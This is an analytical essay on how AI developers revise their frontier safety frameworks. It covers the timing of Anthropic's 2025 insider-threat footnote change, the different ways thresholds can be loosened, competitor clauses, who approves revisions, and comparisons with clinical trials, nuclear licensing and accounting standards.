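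Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process weights, which is easier to get. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote had been worded that way, and he said he would push for a clarification.

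Habryka himself thought his scenario was unlikely, and another participant noted that Amazon builds its servers so that no employee can read customers' data. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. The argument still matters for judging the amendment, because Anthropic used a footnote it had called minor to answer a question about three of the world's largest technology companies. Its uncertainty about the wording may be a sign of hurried drafting, though many policies written without hurry are badly worded too.

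### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that an older promise had lapsed. In 2023 the company had said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had now released a model under ASL-3, but its policy contained no full definition of ASL-4.

Much like a trial protocol, the promise was intended to define the next level before any model came near it. Before Anthropic continued training a model that had triggered its ASL-3 evaluations, the 2023 policy called for a description of the capabilities that would require ASL-4 and for "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to them.

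A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was correct. Version 2.2 described, for example, a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop CBRN weapons. But this answered only half of the complaint, because the policy did not contain the warning sign evaluations. Anthropic promised more information about the safeguards "in a future update".

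Anthropic had dropped the promise about evaluations in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In that version's changelog, it said that thresholds don't come in neat groups, so preparing tests level by level would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on Anthropic's web page mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

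Anthropic also dropped this promise at an awkward time, 52 days before releasing the first model it would have applied to. The old deadline was the point in training at which a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. Anthropic didn't say when Opus 4 reached that point, so outsiders can't tell how close the deadline was, or whether it had already passed. But the reason Anthropic gave for the change has nothing to do with Opus 4, and Anthropic had warned in its first RSP that the framework would "evolve over time".

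Anthropic did test Opus 4 for ASL-4 capabilities before release and concluded that it didn't need the higher standard. The model's *System Card* (2025) includes a section on "ASL-4 expert red teaming", in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities. So the company had tests by then, but it hadn't publicly committed to them before the results came in. The levels have since lost most of their importance, and version 3.4, of July 2026, covers them in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs".

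### An illustration of what timing is worth

How suspicious a reader should be of an eight-day gap depends on what else could have caused it. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that a developer loosens its framework once in a given year, and that one of its models triggers the relevant safeguards at some point. If the two events are unrelated, the chance that the loosening falls in the two weeks before the trigger is 2/52, or about 4%. If the developer made the change for convenience, a date just before the trigger is much more likely. Call it 0.5. Dividing one probability by the other shows how strongly the timing favors convenience over coincidence:

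0.5 ÷ (2/52) = 13

That is 13 to 1, which sounds damning. But a developer who is about to apply a standard for the first time also has an honest reason to read it closely, and may find requirements that make no sense. Suppose that a change prompted by honest review has a 0.25 chance of falling in the same two weeks. The comparison is then:

0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2

So the timing is only twice as likely if the developer acted for convenience as it is if the developer acted on an honest review. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the developer acted for convenience should raise that estimate to 76% if coincidence is the only alternative, but to just 33% if honest review is the only alternative.

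Honest review is a plausible explanation for the change in version 2.2. Anthropic was putting more than 100 new security controls in place, and outside auditors had examined its early designs and suggested important improvements. People doing that work would have studied every line of the standard, including the footnotes. If honest review were just as likely as convenience to produce a change at that moment, the ratio would be 1 and the timing would not be evidence for either explanation.

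The 13 to 1 figure also holds only if the reader didn't go looking for a suspicious case. If a developer loosens its thresholds four times in a year for unrelated reasons, there is about a 15% chance that at least one change falls in the two-week window, and critics will naturally write about that one. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. When revisions and model releases are both that frequent, some will fall close together by chance.

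### When does a developer know?

Outsiders often can't tell whether a change to a clinical trial came before or after researchers unblinded the data, even though unblinding happens at a definite moment. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, a 2023 study of trials at German university hospitals, could identify changes made after a trial was complete, but had no data on whether they came before or after the data lock, when researchers stop adding to the dataset.

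AI developers have no blinding. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and generally repeated every test on each one. It put the scores into a report for the people deciding which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic published many of the results but not the dates on which its staff first saw them. The public learned about Opus 4 on 22 May, but staff had been following its scores for an unknown period before that.

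Anthropic had reason to expect those scores even earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic concluded that the model's successors would soon be near or past the threshold. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. It gave no date for the decision, but must have made it well before 14 May to have time to build the controls.

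In the case of the insider footnote, the result that mattered was whether Anthropic's own defenses would have satisfied the old footnote. The model's score is less helpful here because Anthropic was going to apply ASL-3 to its next top model however well it scored. The company might well have amended the footnote after a lower score too, since it would have faced the same security standard on the same day. If its defenses would have satisfied the old footnote, the amendment gained Anthropic very little, and its stated reasons become more believable. If they would not have, the amendment spared the company temporary measures, a delay or a breach of its policy.

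Anthropic's report on the activation doesn't settle this, because it assesses the controls only against the new wording. It does suggest that the company had little margin elsewhere, since the standard was expected to require roughly 5 to 10% of employees to work on security and Anthropic had 5.2%.

A reader should therefore look for the earliest sign that the developer expected to reach the threshold, not the date of the public announcement. That sign could be the first test of a model snapshot, a warning in the documents for an earlier model, or the start of work on the safeguards. By that standard, Anthropic changed the footnote after it knew that the requirement was about to apply. The change therefore lacks the protection that blinding gives an amended trial, and has to be judged on its reasons.

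### What would settle the question

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing dates. They could state in a system card when each round of testing ended and when they decided which safeguards the model needed. If the results are too sensitive to release at the time, they can publish a hash of the file straight away and the file itself later. A developer that changes a safeguard requirement could publish a dated assessment of whether it met the old requirement on the day it adopted the new one. Such an assessment from 13 May 2025 would answer most of Greenblatt's questions.

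A notice period would help even if the developer kept its results private. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but it set no minimum, so a few minutes' notice would be enough. If the company had needed to give 90 days' notice before loosening a rule, it would have released Opus 4 under the old footnote, and critics would have had until August to ask what "sophisticated insider" meant. The drawback is that a developer would have to keep following a rule it believes is pointless, perhaps at great expense. Changes that tighten a rule shouldn't have to wait, since a delay would only prolong the danger.

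A developer could also apply each loosening only to models whose training starts after the revision. This is the closest equivalent to amending a trial's plan before the data come in, because nobody can have tested a model that doesn't exist yet. It works better for capability thresholds than for security standards, because weights from several models may be on the same systems, and the developer would have to keep the stricter protections until it retired the last model that needed them. The developer would also have to define what counts as a new model. Otherwise it could give an existing model more training, call it new and apply the looser rule immediately.

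## Did the threshold get stricter or looser?

When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, the rule clearly became looser. Changes to a threshold are harder to judge, because a developer can loosen one in four ways. It can raise the "if", so that a model has to be more capable before the developer must act. It can make the "if" vaguer, so that nobody can be certain when a model has met it. It can weaken the "then", which is the action the developer must take. Or it can leave both unchanged and require more proof that a model has crossed the threshold.

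The revisions made from 2024 to 2026 include examples of all four. The wording from Meta and from Google DeepMind's older version is taken from passages that Zhu reproduces.

| What loosened | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trigger | Anthropic, 2023: "50% aggregate success rate" on listed autonomy tasks | Anthropic, 2024: able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" |
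| Vaguer trigger | Google DeepMind, February 2025: "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Google DeepMind, September 2025: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Weaker consequence | Meta, 2025: "Do not release" | Meta, 2026: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| More proof needed | Google DeepMind, February 2025: a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development | Google DeepMind, September 2025: one that "has been used" to do so |

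### Anthropic's autonomy tasks

In its first RSP, Anthropic listed five tasks as early signs that a model could survive on its own. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service and steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Others were closer to ordinary programming, such as adding an administrator's page to Flask, a popular tool for building websites. Anthropic chose tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five.

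Version 2.0 put the trigger much higher. Anthropic turned the ability to do a wide range of such software tasks into the "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. The new threshold was AI that could fully automate a junior researcher's job or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic gave the second of these a number. It estimated that the effective compute of frontier models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with larger training runs contributing a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8 and improvements after training 3. The threshold was two years of that growth in one:

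4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000-fold in a year. So a trigger can rise without becoming vaguer. The part about junior researchers did become vaguer, since Anthropic would judge it by unnamed "representative tasks". But Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the five named tasks were placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially".

Anthropic also softened the consequence by allowing temporary measures instead of the pause it had originally promised. But it kept a pause for the next model in training, and if temporary measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the first model or delete its weights. Someone who compared only the two headline sentences would think the pause had disappeared.

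The change in the burden of proof, however, made the policy stricter. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model had triggered a test, while the 2024 policy treated a model as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could rule that out. Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of this rule.

### Google DeepMind's research threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped three things from the sentence that defines its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: the words "can or", the example of a doubling, and the dates of the baseline.

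Dropping "can or" means that a model that could double the pace of research no longer counts as having reached the threshold if nobody has used it yet. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the main safeguard for this threshold is stronger security against theft, because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones, even if Google hadn't used it yet.

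The change has some merit, because determining what a model has done takes less guesswork than estimating what it could do. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into this kind of research than it does, so its own progress is a reasonable guide to what the model makes possible. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company before a model reaches the danger threshold. If the warnings come early enough, the exact wording of the danger threshold matters less, but the framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds.

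Zhu counted the loss of "2x" as a weakening because the threshold no longer had a numerical anchor. That decision is harder to defend, because "2x" was only an example and Zhu's own rules treat a dropped example as immaterial. It stretches the rule, but it seems right, since nothing else in the sentence indicated how much acceleration is "substantial".

The new baseline could matter even more. "Historical rates" might mean the rates of 2020 to 2024, or the rates of the last few years before each assessment. As an invented example, suppose the pace of AI progress was steady until 2024 and then rose by 30% every year. After three years, the pace would be more than double the fixed 2020 to 2024 baseline (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). But it would level off at about 1.85 times the average of the previous four years and never reach double that average, however long the acceleration continued.

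*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) said that version 3.0 covered more risks and refined how the company assesses them. As Zhu points out, the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened", but this level became harder to apply.

xAI removed a number too, in June 2026. It had previously accepted a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. It now applies "risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security". That is much vaguer, but the old limit would have passed a model that lied 49% of the time, so the new one could turn out stricter in practice. Outsiders have no way of knowing.

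### Meta's High level

Meta rates a model High if it would significantly help someone cause a catastrophic outcome. The company announced in its changelog that it had changed how it responds to such a model.

The old and new responses are more alike than their labels suggest. Even under the old version, Meta planned to add protections that would reduce the risk to a moderate level, and it could presumably have released the model after that. Under the new version, it will not release a High model unless it has "strong additional evidence" that the protections can withstand deliberate attacks and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. That evidence requirement is stricter than before, so the change Zhu labels "weakened" is mixed.

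Meta's default used to be not to release a model that got a High result. Now Meta has to decide whether its protections are good enough, when it already has a finished model and strong reason to hope that they are.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards, or decline to pause, if rivals are proceeding without comparable safeguards. It weakens the response required when a threshold is crossed, but only if other companies act this way.

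In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic originally refused to count other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own would add, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

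A year later, version 2.0 included a footnote under which the threat could come from another company instead of a rogue state. It covered any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not list this footnote in that version's changelog.

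Other companies followed with their own clauses. In April 2025, OpenAI included a clause about less protected rival systems in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and, unlike Anthropic, listed it in the changelog. That September, Google DeepMind wrote that if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing its own probably adds little risk. Zhu found no such provision in the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework. By February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP had an entire appendix on competitors.

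These clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already out there. If anyone can already use an unprotected model to help make a weapon, protecting a second, equally capable model prevents little harm. Google DeepMind makes the related point that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

This only works if the two models are real substitutes. The rival's model may be worse at the one task that matters, or available to fewer people. The rival might also fix its safeguards next month, or a government might force it to withdraw the model. Either change would help much less if a second company had lowered its safeguards by then.

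The clauses can also trigger each other. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, its model could become the poorly protected system that allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards too. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little to the danger. Stelling and colleagues warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. Anthropic had guarded against this in its 2023 footnote by leaving rivals' models out of the comparison.

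A company may never use its competitor clause, so having one is weak evidence of goalpost shifting. The conditions for using the clause are more informative. A company that must first consult a government, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023, faces a much greater obstacle than one that must conclude its own contribution to the risk is small.

### Weighing a revision that moves both ways

All of these revisions contained some changes in each direction. Zhu's counts look like an easy way to net them out:

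| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

By this measure, Meta's revision is one of the best. It strengthened more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. But one of the eleven commitments in the first column is "Do not release", which the revision dropped. A reader who cares about what happens to a dangerous model should give that change more weight than a dozen improvements to reporting.

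The count overstates how much Anthropic's version 2.0 loosened the threshold. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings by almost five to one, yet the new burden of proof later determined how the company treated a real model. OpenAI's revision looks the most one-sided, but OpenAI tightened security around Astra under this version in 2026, at considerable cost. The count can't show whether the Beta edition would have required more.

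A better method is to imagine several models and work out what each version would have required for them. Three models are enough to show the pattern in Anthropic's move from version 1.0 to 2.0.

| Imaginary model | Under version 1.0 | Under version 2.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes three of the five autonomy tasks but couldn't do a junior researcher's job | Training pauses, unless ASL-3 security is ready or Anthropic finds that the test was too cautious | At most, more testing and faster preparation | Looser |
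| Triggers no test, but Anthropic can't show that it is far below the weapons threshold | Training and release continue | Anthropic treats it as having crossed | Stricter |
| Could fully automate a junior researcher's job | ASL-3 safeguards for both security and release | At least ASL-3 security, with stronger security and a case about the model's goals expected | Mixed |

The reader then has to judge which of these models is likely to exist soon. There is time to argue about a looser rule if the model it covers is two years away, but a rule for next month's model may take effect before the argument is settled. Opus 4 turned out to resemble the model in the second row. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2024, and someone who expected the first kind of model to arrive sooner would have been right to worry more about the higher trigger.

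A single exception can cancel several improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is a useful case because more of its changes strengthen the framework than weaken it, and several of the strengthening changes are substantial. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* picked out two main changes. The first introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lead to assessments and protections at a lower level of danger than the existing thresholds. The second raised the recommended security for the three misuse thresholds from level 2 to "2+", which adds defenses against insiders and well-funded criminals. The numbers come from a scale by RAND, a research organization.

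Version 3.1 also made a smaller improvement that a summary would probably leave out. Version 3.0 used "for example" to introduce its list of conditions under which the company would accept the risk of a dangerous model, which left room for accepting it on other grounds. Version 3.1 gives a similar list without those two words.

But Google DeepMind can meet one of those conditions in two ways. It can apply the recommended level of security, or it can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. The company raised the recommended level but kept the alternative, so it could still accept security below 2+. The higher recommendation still matters, because someone would have to justify falling short of it, but it constrains the company less than it appears to. Strengthening a requirement is sure to make a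 rule stricter only if the developer can't choose an easier one instead.

OpenAI's exemption for derived models is also an exception of this kind. Under it, OpenAI presumes that a model is still safe after fine-tuning or compression, whereas Anthropic, under version 2.0, presumed that a model was dangerous if there was doubt.

Version 3.1 also has weaker passages. Google DeepMind used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it. If a model sets off an alert but turns out to be far from the danger threshold, the company's response may now include moving the alert, where version 3.0 mentioned extra testing instead. The research threshold kept its September 2025 wording, so the missing number was not restored. On balance the revision still looks like a tightening, because the new lower levels make protections apply earlier and none of the weaker passages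 cancels them.

### Is loosening a bad sign?

Anthropic's autonomy threshold may have been too low. A model could have crossed it by building a web page, carrying out a basic database attack and doing some fine-tuning, none of which comes close to showing that it could survive on its own. The pass mark was also lenient. A model with a 7% chance of completing a task on each try has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which would have been enough to pass.

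A precise number can also be hard to connect to any real danger. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that the 50% mark was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. It suggested stating limits as an added probability of disaster, such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe.

On the other hand, Anthropic set the threshold low on purpose. It wanted models to reach the threshold before they became dangerous, and it reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved quickly. To justify moving the threshold, a developer therefore has to show that a model reached it earlier than the developer intended, not just that the model reached it before becoming dangerous.

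Even an honest developer would probably loosen its thresholds more often than it tightened them. Suppose it sets ten thresholds, five too low and five too high. Its models reach the low ones first, testers find little danger, and the developer raises those thresholds. Nothing draws attention to the other five until a model below one of them causes harm. Anyone who counted the revisions before then would find five loosenings and no tightenings, even though the original mistakes were evenly balanced. This is a reason for caution about Zhu's finding that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments were for the worse.

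However, this only explains why developers would raise a trigger. When a model crosses a low threshold harmlessly, its developer may learn that the right number is higher, but not that there should be no number or that a truly dangerous model needs weaker safeguards. Vaguer triggers and weaker consequences are therefore more suspicious than higher triggers, and need a different explanation. An honest developer would also look for thresholds that are too high, as Google DeepMind seems to have done when it added its tracked levels.

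Another objection to treating every loosening as a bad sign is that it would reward vagueness and give the worst reputations to the developers who were specific early on. If Google DeepMind had written "substantially accelerating" from the beginning, there would have been no "2x" to remove and no removal for Zhu to notice. A developer who expects critics to object to any loosening is better off without numbers, because it can reinterpret a vague rule without editing it.

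It is hard to say how often developers keep thresholds vague to avoid being punished for loosening them. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. But five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection have published only one labelled version, so nobody can have punished them for loosening it. They may have been vague because they saw others punished, or for simpler reasons, such as not knowing what number to choose.

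The objection is a good argument against banning loosenings, but not against asking for more evidence when one occurs. The two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose that loosening a threshold wrongly would do nine times as much damage as wrongly keeping it, and let *p* be the probability that the threshold really is too strict. Loosening is worthwhile only if the expected cost of keeping the threshold is greater than the expected cost of loosening it:

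*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9

which means that *p* has to be above 90%. By the same reasoning, a developer should tighten a threshold as soon as there is more than a 10% chance that it is too lax. The ratio of nine is invented, and people who worry less about catastrophe would choose a smaller one, but the standards differ whenever a missed danger costs more than a needless delay. A developer also gains from loosening in ways that the public doesn't, which is a further reason not to take its own estimate of *p* on trust.

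Anthropic's first RSP had a procedure that fits this standard fairly well. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and then study whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy, with its board's approval, before training resumed. Anthropic could still loosen the threshold, but its training would be delayed while it made its case.

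Critics can remove most of the reward for vagueness by judging how specific a framework is as well as how it has changed. A developer that never set a numerical threshold would then get a poor mark from the start, while one that raised its threshold could still get a good mark if it published the test results behind the change.

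## Who approved the change?

Under its first RSP, Anthropic could not use a loosened test to resume training until its board had approved the new policy. The protection this gave depends on who could have refused and what they knew. To judge any revision, a reader needs to know who proposes it, who approves it, who only gives advice, and who can reverse it later. Developers don't always publish this information. Stelling and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, even over steps as serious as a pause.

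| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a revision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Approves it | Board | Chief executive or a delegate | Not specified |
| Advises but can't refuse | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Can reverse it | Nobody named, though the trust can replace directors | Board | Not specified |
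| Approves a single release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic has the clearest procedure of the three. The board approves changes to the RSP "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders whose job is to hold the company to its mission. But some of the people who propose a change also approve it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share offering, lists Dario Amodei as both chief executive and a director. His sister, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and chairs the board. The RSP does not require either of them to abstain.

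The trustees are in a better position to be impartial. Anthropic (2026) noted that they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. They can only advise on changes to the RSP, but, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Under the structure in the registration statement, those directors will make up a majority of the board. Trustees who strongly opposed a revision could therefore replace the directors and hope that the new ones undid it, though they would be unlikely to do so over a minor change. The founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

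OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's board must approve a revision before it takes effect, whereas OpenAI can go ahead unless its board intervenes. A busy or poorly informed board is more likely to let a change through under OpenAI's arrangement.

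Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's plan when a model set off an alert: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Naming the councils let outsiders ask who sat on them and whether they had met, although all three were internal and so didn't provide an independent check.

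### Power over the rule and power over a release

Google DeepMind's councils approved what the company would do about a particular model. Approving a change to the threshold is a separate power, and developers tend to describe it in much less detail.

Anthropic's trust has gained power over individual decisions but not over the policy itself. If a marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where the previous version only required consultation. But all these powers come from the RSP, which the board can amend without the trust's approval as long as it consults the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, which presumably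 includes deciding whether a marginal risk argument plays a major role.

OpenAI's committee can also halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general made this power a condition of allowing the company to restructure in October 2025. The committee could therefore stop a dangerous release even if the framework allowed it. But it would have to do so under the commercial pressure that setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid.

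Staff can also change how a threshold works without changing the policy. In the first year of the RSP, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with other tests. It later acknowledged that the policy arguably required a formal update for this, which would have needed the board's approval. Anthropic believed the new tests were a better measure, and it may have been right. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity and ended the board's role in approving tests, so the board's approval of a threshold no longer implies that it approved the tests for it.

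### What approval can show

Approval is evidence about a revision only if the approver would have refused a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a reader sees a 20% chance that a developer loosened a threshold for convenience. Suppose also that the approver refuses half of all changes made for convenience and 5% of honest ones. If the approver accepts this change, the chance that it was made for convenience falls to about 12%:

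(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

An approver who refuses only a tenth of the convenient changes leaves the estimate at 19%, so finding out who signed is hardly worthwhile.

Approvers might refuse so rarely because they gain from the release. Executives and directors who own shares may be sincere, but they bear part of the cost of every delay. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. This legal form gives directors some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't tell them when to do so. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes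 costly".

Approvers with nothing to gain can still be too lenient if all their evidence comes from the developer. Anthropic's own experts write its Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report before sending it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the staff's feedback. GovAI considered the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust and has 30 days to comment, so the directors may have finished considering the report before the review arrives. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first and may later require this.

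Access to private data can lead an outsider to a different conclusion from the company's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic declared in a new filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Although the timing doesn't show that METR changed anyone's mind, the case shows that a reviewer with enough access can raise a doubt that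 directors would want to hear before voting on a threshold.

Anthropic requires its reviewers to address the reasoning in a Risk Report, its redactions and ways to reduce the risks, but doesn't ask them to judge whether a recent change to the RSP was justified. It also has stricter independence rules for reviewers than for the directors who approve such changes. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, while the RSP sets no such conditions for directors.

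### Has anyone ever refused?

An approver would show its independence most convincingly by refusing a revision. No public record shows Anthropic's board or trust, OpenAI's board or any of Google's councils refusing a proposed revision or sending one back for changes. Anthropic's changelog lists no votes, objections or rejected drafts.

This silence may mean that directors approve everything, or that executives drop a proposal as soon as they hear that a director dislikes it. In the second case, the board has real influence without ever having to vote against anything. The trustees could also have asked for the powers they gained in version 3.2, and the public would have no way of knowing.

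Companies could clear up some of this with little effort by publishing, with each revision, the date of the vote, any dissent, the evidence the approvers saw and any changes they required. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the board voted and that the trust was consulted beforehand. The trustees could also use their commentary at the end of Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) to say which revisions they had opposed.

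### How nuclear operators change their rules

American nuclear power plants have faced the same problem for decades. Operators constantly need to change equipment and procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't approve every new valve. But operators shouldn't be able to relax a safety limit because a reactor has come close to it.

The technical specifications in a nuclear plant's license work much like if-then commitments. They include conditions that the reactor must meet while running. If it stops meeting one, the operator has to take a specified remedial step or shut the reactor down. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, separates changes that operators can make alone from those that need permission. An operator always needs a license amendment from the NRC to alter the technical specifications. For other changes to the plant described in its safety analysis, the operator checks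 eight criteria. These include whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or replace the method used to calculate safety. A change that meets any of the criteria also needs an amendment. Otherwise, the operator can go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

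An AI developer under a similar rule could fix a confusing sentence or improve a test on its own, but would need outside permission to raise a threshold or weaken the response to crossing it. Such a rule would have required Anthropic to explain in writing why its May 2025 footnote on insiders didn't increase the risk of theft more than minimally.

The NRC also handles urgent requests sensibly. It normally gives the public notice of an amendment and time to comment, but it can skip this step in an emergency, such as when a plant would otherwise have to shut down. It won't do so if the operator created the emergency by applying too late. Similarly, a developer that had watched its models approach a threshold for months would find it hard to argue that it needed a new threshold immediately.

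The weakness of the system is that operators decide for themselves which changes need prior approval. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant after concluding under 50.59 that the new design did not need it. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, inspectors found that many others had worn out far too early, and the following year Edison closed the plant permanently. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's own inspectors had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation. So even with a regulator, someone has to check the changes a company classes as harmless. It is also harder to say what a "minimal" increase in risk would be for AI, because nuclear engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail and AI developers have nothing as good for catastrophic misuse.

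### Should an independent body write the thresholds?

A more ambitious proposal is to have an outside body write the rules instead of developers. Gallagher points to accounting, where a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the rules for American public companies. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Companies prepare their accounts and auditors check them, but neither writes the rules for what counts as profit.

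Gallagher argues that independent audits would not be enough while companies write the standards. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company complied with it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an alternative called regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wanted. It would then license and oversee competing private bodies that would work out the technical methods for achieving them. Competition might make these bodies more inventive, but if developers could choose among them, the most lenient might attract the most customers.

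Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In version 3.1 of its RSP, it wrote that the best way to implement its industry recommendations was probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. No such body exists, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks.

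The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards. But accountants, not legislators, write accounting rules, and FASB's members have to cut ties with their former employers before they start. An AI standards body could hire people from the developers on the same terms. It would have to compete with the developers' salaries, and it would need the kind of access to unpublished results that METR had, because much of the evidence about where a threshold belongs never leaves the companies.

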